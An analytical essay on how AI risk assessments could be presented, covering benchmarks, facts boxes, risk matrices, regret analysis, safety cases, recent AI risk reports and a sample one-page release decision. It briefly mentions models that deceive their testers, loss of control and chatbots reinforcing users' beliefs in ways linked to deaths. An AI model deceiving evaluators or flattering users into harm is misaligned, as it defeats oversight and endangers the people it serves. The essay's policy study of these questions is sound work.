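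Safety benchmarks, the standard tests that companies run on AI models, are a proxy for real-world harm, much as tumour growth is a proxy for survival in cancer trials. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79 percent reduce safety to a pass or fail rate. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harms, and only 14 of those justify the distinction. So a model that fails 2 percent of a test by being rude can get the same score as one that fails 2 percent by explaining how to make a poison.

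Benchmark scores also leave out how often people make dangerous requests. Suppose two services each handle 100 million requests a day with a model that gives harmful answers to 2 percent of dangerous requests. If 1 request in 1,000 is dangerous on one service and 1 in 10,000 on the other, they give 2,000 and 200 harmful answers a day. An analyst needs these daily counts to fill in the harm column, and benchmarks don't provide them.

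### What readers learn from a table

Researchers at Dartmouth Medical School designed a "drug facts box", a short table of what happened to people in trials who did and didn't take a drug. Wiencke's *Drug info boxes contain "just the facts, ma'am"* describes the researchers' two national randomised trials of the box, published in 2009. The trials had 231 and 219 participants aged 35 to 70, according to the health website The Doctor Will See You Now.

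In one trial, people saw advertisements for two heartburn drugs, with either facts boxes or the usual small print. Of those who saw the boxes, 70 percent recognised that one drug was a lot more effective, compared with 8 percent of the others. In the other trial, 72 percent of people with a box correctly identified how much a heart drug reduced the risk of a heart attack, compared with 9 percent of those without one. Of the people without a box, 65 percent overestimated the drug's benefit by a factor of ten or more.

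These differences can't be credited to layout alone, because the ordinary advertisements gave no data on how well the drugs worked. To test format separately, Brick, McDowell and Freeman (2020), in *Risk communication in tables versus text*, gave 2,305 people in Britain identical facts about either antibiotics for ear infections or flu vaccines, as a table or as text, and asked 12 questions. Those who read the table scored 0.39 standard deviations higher, so a typical reader of the table did better than about 65 percent of those who read the text. Six weeks later the advantage had shrunk to 0.12. People with the table did not feel better informed or trust the information more, and they made the same treatment choices.

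Brick and colleagues had predicted that choices would not change, since neither treatment was clearly right or wrong, so their trial doesn't prove that formats never affect decisions. In the heartburn trial, 68 percent of the people with facts boxes chose the better drug, compared with 31 percent of the others. Most likely, supplying the missing numbers matters a great deal and their arrangement matters somewhat. The evidence is still fairly thin. *Efficacy of Three Numerical Presentation Formats on Lay People's Comprehension* reports that a German guideline on health information could include only two small trials of fact boxes, and so made no clear recommendation.

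A facts box's comparison column, which shows how often harms occur without the product, would be especially useful for AI. Ordinary drug leaflets list side effects without showing how many would have happened anyway. If 20 in 100 people get headaches on a drug and 18 in 100 get them on a dummy pill, the drug causes about 2 of the 20. *Alternative package leaflets improve people's understanding of drug side effects* tested this kind of table against the standard leaflet, asking people separately how often side effects occurred and whether the drug caused them. An AI assessment with one column for the new model and one for the models already on sale would show the new model's absolute risk and the marginal risk it adds.

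### Words, colours and grids

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives its probability words fixed meanings, such as above 90 percent for "very likely" and below 10 percent for "very unlikely." In 2009 the psychologist David Budescu and two colleagues asked 223 volunteers to read 13 sentences from the panel's 2007 report and estimate the probability that each one expressed. Their estimates were closer to 50 percent than the panel intended, and varied with their views on climate change.

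*On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009), a post on the project management blog Eight to Late, points out that interpretations of probability words varied hugely even among people who had specific guidelines. Printing the range next to the word, as in "very unlikely (less than 10 percent)", worked better, whatever the reader's politics. Budescu's team later found the same pattern in 24 countries. Similarly, *Words or numbers?*, a review of ten randomised studies of drug leaflets, found that people overestimated the risk of side effects when leaflets described it in words instead of figures.

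Anthropic's phrase "very low but not negligible" is more open to misreading than the climate panel's terms, because the company has published no numerical range for it. The experiments suggest that many readers will take it to mean a bigger risk than the company intends, while others will take it to mean "safe".

The climate panel's best-known chart, first published in 2001, is nicknamed "burning embers". Each of its five bars stands for a reason for concern: threatened ecosystems, extreme weather, the uneven spread of harm, total worldwide damage, and large abrupt changes such as the collapse of an ice sheet. The vertical axis shows global temperature, and each bar darkens from white through yellow to red as the risk grows. Purple, which the panel added later, marks very high risks that include irreversible damage. In 2022 the panel estimated that the risk of large abrupt changes goes from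 moderate to high between 1.5 and 2.5 degrees of warming.

The IPCC's "burning embers" chart handles irreversible, uneven and rare harms better than most formats because it gives them separate bars and doesn't combine them into a total. However, it omits benefits, and its colours rest on expert judgement. The panel left the chart out of its 2007 report after some governments objected. An AI version could have bars for fraud, lost work, weapons and loss of control, but it would need a measure for its vertical axis. The climate chart uses temperature, and AI researchers have no agreed scale of capability to use instead, as the argument over perplexity showed.

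Risk matrices look similar but are much less reliable. A matrix is a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other, usually in words such as "rare" and "major", with each cell given a traffic-light colour. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) points out that people like them because they are simple and seem to work without data. In 2008 the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10 percent of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

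The matrix can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose it has two levels of probability, divided at 50 percent, and two levels of loss, divided at 50.

| Hazard | Probability | Loss | Expected loss | Matrix rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 70 percent | 5 | 3.5 | Medium |
| B | 40 percent | 35 | 14 | Low |
| C | 5 percent | 70 | 3.5 | Medium |

The only hazard rated "low" has four times the expected loss of the others. This happens when severe harms are rare and mild ones are common, and then a coin toss can do better than the matrix. According to another Eight to Late (2009) post, this situation is quite common, and it applies to AI, where scams happen every day and the worst disasters have never happened. If the top category, "catastrophic," means more than 1,000 deaths, the grid also puts a very bad flood and extinction in the same cell.

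Better design helps a little. The Winton Centre's *The Risk Matrix* describes a grid whose cells get bigger as the risk rises, which the British government used in its 2020 National Risk Register. Members of the public who used it answered 11 of 18 questions correctly when comparing risks. If each question offered two choices, guessing would have got 9 right. An article from Wolters Kluwer, which sells safety software, recommends that companies stop debating whether a probability is a 3 or a 4 and instead work out how an accident could happen and which controls would prevent it.

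### Mapping disagreement and testing many futures

These formats help little when people disagree about what counts. In the late 1990s Andy Stirling and Sue Mayer tried multi-criteria mapping on a British dispute over genetically modified oilseed rape, interviewing 12 people from different sides.

1. Consider a shared set of options, such as organic farming or the modified crop under various controls, and add any that are missing.
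2. Choose criteria, such as the effect on wildlife or on farmers' incomes.
3. Score every option on every criterion twice, once on optimistic assumptions and once on pessimistic ones.
4. Give each criterion a weight.

The researchers multiply scores by weights and add the results, so each person gets a low and a high total for every option. They compare these ranges between people but don't average them into one group range.

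Suppose an AI engineer and a hospital security manager score two release plans from 0 to 100 on benefits and security. Both give a staged release 70 to 90 for benefits and 30 to 70 for security, and a release to vetted customers 30 to 50 for benefits and 70 to 90 for security. The engineer puts 70 percent of the weight on benefits, and the manager puts 80 percent on security.

| Person | Staged release | Vetted customers only |
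| --- | --- | --- |
| Engineer | 58 to 84 | 42 to 62 |
| Security manager | 38 to 74 | 62 to 82 |

The manager and the engineer agree on every fact. Better evidence that the staged release is secure could raise the manager's lowest total from 38 to 70, so a security test is worth running if the manager's support matters. The engineer would prefer the staged release with or without the test.

Multi-criteria mapping shows uneven harms only if the researchers interview some of the people who would suffer them, and a dozen interviews can't represent a country. Scores also have a floor, so a participant might give 0 to both a plan that risks a bad year and one that risks extinction. Anyone who cares about the difference needs to rule out the second plan on principle, which the method allows.

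In robust decision analysis, which researchers at RAND developed, analysts test each policy against many possible futures and look for a policy that does tolerably well in nearly all of them. They can measure this by regret, which is how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best policy for that future.

The three release plans from the discussion of limits can serve as an example. Suppose that, compared with a release to everyone, a staged release cuts the chance of a permanent loss of 100,000 units to a twentieth, and a vetted release cuts it to a hundredth. The table gives each plan's net benefit if the chance under a release to everyone is 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10.

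| Chance if released to everyone | Everyone at once | In stages | Vetted customers only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100,000 | 999 | 900 | 600 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 895 | 599 |
| 1 in 10 | −9,000 | 400 | 500 |
| Largest regret | 9,500 | 100 | 399 |

The staged release is not the best plan in any of the table's three futures, but it is close to the best in each. The analyst did not have to decide how likely those futures are, but still had to decide how extreme a future to include. If the table included a future with a chance above about 18 percent, the release to vetted customers would have the smallest maximum regret. Deciding where to cap losses raises the same problem, and no assessment format removes it.

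A scenario set is a simpler version that describes a handful of possible futures, usually without probabilities. The OECD published one for AI in 2026, in which progress up to 2030 stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Because each scenario has to be internally consistent, an analyst can't easily combine the cured diseases of one with the mild harms of another. However, readers may treat every scenario as equally likely, or settle on the one in the middle. A detailed scenario can also seem more probable than a vague one, although each added detail makes it less probable.

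### Arguments that a system is safe

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. The writer starts with an overall claim and divides it into smaller claims until each rests on a test, a calculation or a record. British regulators made offshore oil companies write them after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

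Anthropic organised part of its August *Risk Report* this way, with eight main claims about misaligned models. One claim has separate parts for reversible and irreversible threats, which is an advantage over a single rating. But doubt accumulates over a long argument. If the conclusion needs all eight claims, and a reader is 95 percent sure of each for unrelated reasons, the reader should be only about 66 percent sure of the whole argument. The argument therefore can't by itself support a very small probability of disaster, although the remaining 34 percent isn't the chance of disaster, since a claim can fail without anyone being hurt.

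The company seeking approval normally writes the safety case, and it may assume the conclusion it is supposed to prove. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review three years later found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe. Safety cases also omit benefits and rarely address who bears the remaining risk. They are best suited to checking whether a system stays below a risk limit, provided that someone else challenges the argument first.

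### AI assessments now in use

The International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is the best-known public assessment of AI risk. The 2026 edition, published in February, covers eight kinds of risk in three groups: misuse, such as cyberattacks; malfunctions, such as loss of control; and effects on society, such as changes in the job market. It assesses the evidence on each risk but does not combine the risks into a total or recommend policies. A minister can use it to learn what experts know about AI and biological weapons, but not to decide whether to allow a model, because it was not designed to weigh benefits.

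The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) has a wider remit. Its 40 authors come from every region, and Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa chair the panel. The panel aims to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". It calls its analysis "balanced", meaning without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism, so it need not match each benefit with a harm. The report covers benefits such as earlier detection of breast cancer and harms such as deaths linked to chatbots that reinforce users' beliefs.

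The panel covers uneven harms well, reporting that many harms fall disproportionately on disadvantaged people and that the United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. On rare disasters, the panel warns of "catastrophic outcomes" in its executive summary without giving a probability or a size. It also describes an "evidence dilemma", the same problem of late evidence that the Office of Technology Assessment had faced with medical technology. United Nations (2026) announced a first comprehensive report for 2027. A burning-embers chart or a set of ranges would be a good addition, since most governments have no staff who could produce their own.

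Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) differs from both because a company wrote it about itself. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must balance shareholders' interests with the public's. The online summary, Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report*, names the five goals that organise it:

- the technical problems of AI safety are solved
- safe practice is universal and has the backing of law
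- AI strengthens democracy and global stability
- AI expands prosperity and human flourishing
- everyone shares AI's benefits.

The goals include avoiding "severe, irreversible harms" and spreading the gains, which many company reports ignore. But a report organized by goals shows harms only as distance from a goal, and nobody can measure how far the world is from solving AI safety. The foreword's examples are benefits, and most measure activity. The World Health Organization's Africa office now writes its Ebola situation report in under an hour instead of up to a day. Security teams used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious software flaws, though finding a flaw reduces harm only once someone fixes it.

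Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, reports that experts think Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it benefits society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told her that the test will come when the public benefit is costly. If an assessment format required Anthropic to report the same measures every year, including ones that got worse, readers could see what it gave up when profit and public benefit conflicted.

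### A one-page assessment of a model release

Suppose a company has finished a new general-purpose model and will keep its weights private. For the next three months, it could sell access to everyone or only to 200 vetted organisations. The figures below are invented and count only the new model's effects beyond those of models already on sale.

| Effect over three months | Open release | Vetted release | Who gains or bears it | Evidence |
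| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benefit: customers' time saved | $80–240 million | $5–15 million | Paying customers, mostly in rich countries | Fair: trials of the previous model |
| Benefit: serious software flaws fixed | 100–400 | 80–350 | Everyone who uses the software | Weak |
| Reversible harm: fraud | $5–30 million | Under $1 million | Victims, few of them customers | Moderate: bank reports |
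| Reversible harm: lost freelance income | $10–60 million | $1–4 million | Mostly translators and illustrators | Weak |
| Irreversible harm: private records exposed | 20,000–500,000 people | 1,000–20,000 people | Patients and clients of hacked organisations | Weak |
| Irreversible harm: chance of an attack that kills over 10,000 people | 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2 million to 1 in 50,000 | Anyone, anywhere | Very weak: small trials and expert opinion |
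| Effect on rivals' speed | Unknown | Unknown | Everyone | None |

The lower part of the page turns these estimates into a decision.

| Question | Answer |
| --- | --- |
| Which limit applies? | The chance of an attack that kills over 10,000 people must be below 1 in 10,000 at the pessimistic end. The open release fails and the vetted release passes. |
| What is the judgement? | Vetted release for three months. |
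| What would change it? | Open release, if a controlled trial brings the pessimistic estimate below the limit. Withdrawal, if a key safeguard is off for more than a day. |
| Who decides? | The board, after an outside evaluator has rated the same evidence. The chief executive may delay the release but may not exceed the limit. |
| When does the decision end? | After three months, when the company must write a new page or stop selling access. |

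An analyst can still calculate a single figure from the rows with prices. At the midpoint of each range, the open release has benefits of $160 million and harms of $52.5 million, a ratio of about 3:1. The vetted release has benefits of $10 million and harms of $3 million, which is also about 3:1. The net benefits are $107.5 million and $7 million, so the limit costs about $100 million over the three months, and the board should see that figure.

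Adding the possible attack to the calculation shows why the board might accept the cost. At $10 million a life and the pessimistic chances, the open release stays ahead only if the attack would kill fewer than about 21,000 people on average. With the optimistic chances, it stays ahead up to about 2.2 million deaths. Nobody has the data to choose between the two sets of chances. Applying the limit doesn't require an average death toll, but it does depend on the 1 in 2,000 estimate, which is also weak. The trial listed under "what would change it" is therefore probably the best use of the three months.

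### Matching the format to the decision

Wang and colleagues observe that doctors, patients and insurers need different information from the same drug trials. Doctors need to know what is still uncertain, patients want to know how a drug would affect their daily lives, and insurers want to know whether it is better than a cheaper one. The needs of people who make decisions about AI differ at least as much.

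| Decision | Formats that fit | Use for a single figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Release a model | One-page table with a limit, and a safety case behind it | Comparing the plans that pass |
| Write a rule | Robust analysis and multi-criteria mapping | Cost of complying |
| Fund safety research | Ranked lists with ranges, one for each type of project | Cost per result among similar projects |
| Pause development | Scenarios, and a dated list of conditions for resuming | Cost of each month of delay |

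For release decisions, Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that governments legally require developers to publish a "system card" describing the tests whenever they release a significantly more capable model, and a risk report at least every six months. An independent evaluator would review the risk report. Readers of the public version should be able to reach a similar conclusion about the risk as they would if they knew everything the company knows. METR's complaints about removed evidence suggest this will be hard to achieve.

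Anthropic has proposed grounds on which a government agency could act, one of which is that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with its safeguards. That test leaves out benefits, whereas Anthropic's own policy weighs them against risks. Under one option, the agency could act only on what the company's assessment or the evaluator had found, or on faults in how they did the work, and not on its own view of the risk. The format of the assessment would then have legal force, because the agency would have little to act on if a risk report never stated the level of risk clearly.

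Unlike a release, a rule will apply to models that nobody has built. A legislature can't fill in the one-page table for those models, but it can ask which version of the rule does tolerably well whether AI stalls or accelerates. Rules also produce lasting winners and losers. Interviews like Stirling and Mayer's, including people who expect to lose work or pay higher electricity bills, would show whether a dispute is about facts that a study could address or whether another study would only delay the vote.

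Ratios are best suited to decisions about funding safety research, because funders have fixed budgets. Projects that find software flaws can be ranked well by the cost of each serious flaw fixed. The ratio is much less useful for comparing these projects with research into whether models deceive their testers, since estimates of how much that research reduces the risk could be wrong by a factor of 100. A funder could divide the budget between the two kinds of research by judgement and then rank projects within each.

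A pause needs a different page, since the main question is what people will do with the time. The page should name the test or safeguard that researchers expect to finish and by when, who else is pausing, and what happens if the work fails. It should also estimate the losses from each month of delay, including lives. Without an end condition, officials would have to renew or abandon the pause under whatever pressure they faced.

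A single benefit-to-harm ratio is enough for many everyday decisions. Suppose a tax office gets 1 million letters a year, and AI software could sort them for $1 less per letter. Staff send 1 percent of letters to the wrong department, the software sends 2 percent, and each mistake costs $15 to fix. The office would save $1 million on sorting and spend $150,000 fixing the extra mistakes, a ratio of about 6.7:1. Even if the software misdirected 5 percent, the office would save $400,000 overall. The ratio is enough here because the harm is small and repairable, and staff can measure it within weeks. Before relying on it, they should check whether the mistakes fall mainly on one group, such as people who write in poor English.

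### Long, selective and late

Defenders of the single figure complain that itemised assessments are too long to read. That is a fair complaint about the International AI Safety Report, but less so about a facts box, which fits on part of a page. A fixed length would force the writers to choose what matters, and others could then dispute their choice. The writers should therefore publish the longer analysis as well, and cite the relevant part of it in each row of the box.

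People can also quote only the rows of a table that suit them. A company would quote the time saved and a campaigner the chance of an attack. Ratios can be quoted selectively too, as when a headline dropped Altman's exception for catastrophic risk, but a table gives a selective reader more to choose from. The most useful protection is to fix the rows before anyone knows the results and keep them the same from one release to the next, much as drug researchers register a trial's main outcome in advance. If a company then dropped a row because the results were bad, the public could see that it was missing.

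The complaint that lists postpone the verdict has some historical basis, since the Office of Technology Assessment gave Congress options without recommending one. But that was a decision about the office's role, and the FDA's table does end with a judgement on whether to approve the drug. An assessment can contain a verdict if it names who must reach one and states what happens if they don't. In the one-page example, the company has to stop selling access after three months unless someone signs a new page.

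These replies are plausible, but no one seems to have tested them on the people who make decisions about AI. The facts-box trials used members of the public considering medicines. Officials may already know how to question a ratio, or may be so short of time that they skip the table.

A trial could recruit legislative staff, regulators and company policy staff from several countries. Each person would judge a series of invented AI releases. For each case, they would see the same facts in one of four formats, chosen at random: a ratio with a one-line verdict, a one-page table, a table with a net benefit and a limit, or a long report. A simple comparison of two formats would need about 100 people in each group to detect an effect as large as the one Brick and colleagues found. An effect half that size would need about 400, which may be more AI officials than would agree to take part, so it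 makes sense for each person to judge several cases.

The researchers couldn't call anyone's values wrong, but they could look for mistakes that everyone would recognise. Some cases would present the same project with part of its harm counted as a reduction in benefit, which raises the ratio from 10:1 to 19:1 without changing the project's effects. An official who approved one version and rejected the other would be responding to the accounting. Other cases would reorder the rows of the table, which shouldn't affect the decision either. The trial would also include versions of the Repairable, Ruinous and Lopsided projects, to test whether officials noticed that the harm was permanent or fell on ten people, and whether they made the same choice a month later.

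The case for itemised formats would be strong if officials with tables noticed these differences and chose consistently, while those with ratios changed their minds when the accounting method changed. If the choices of officials with tables depended on row order or drifted from month to month, the defenders of a single figure would be right that lists make judgement less consistent. If the format changed what officials understood but not what they decided, as in the British trial, reformers should spend less effort on layout and more on who makes the decision.
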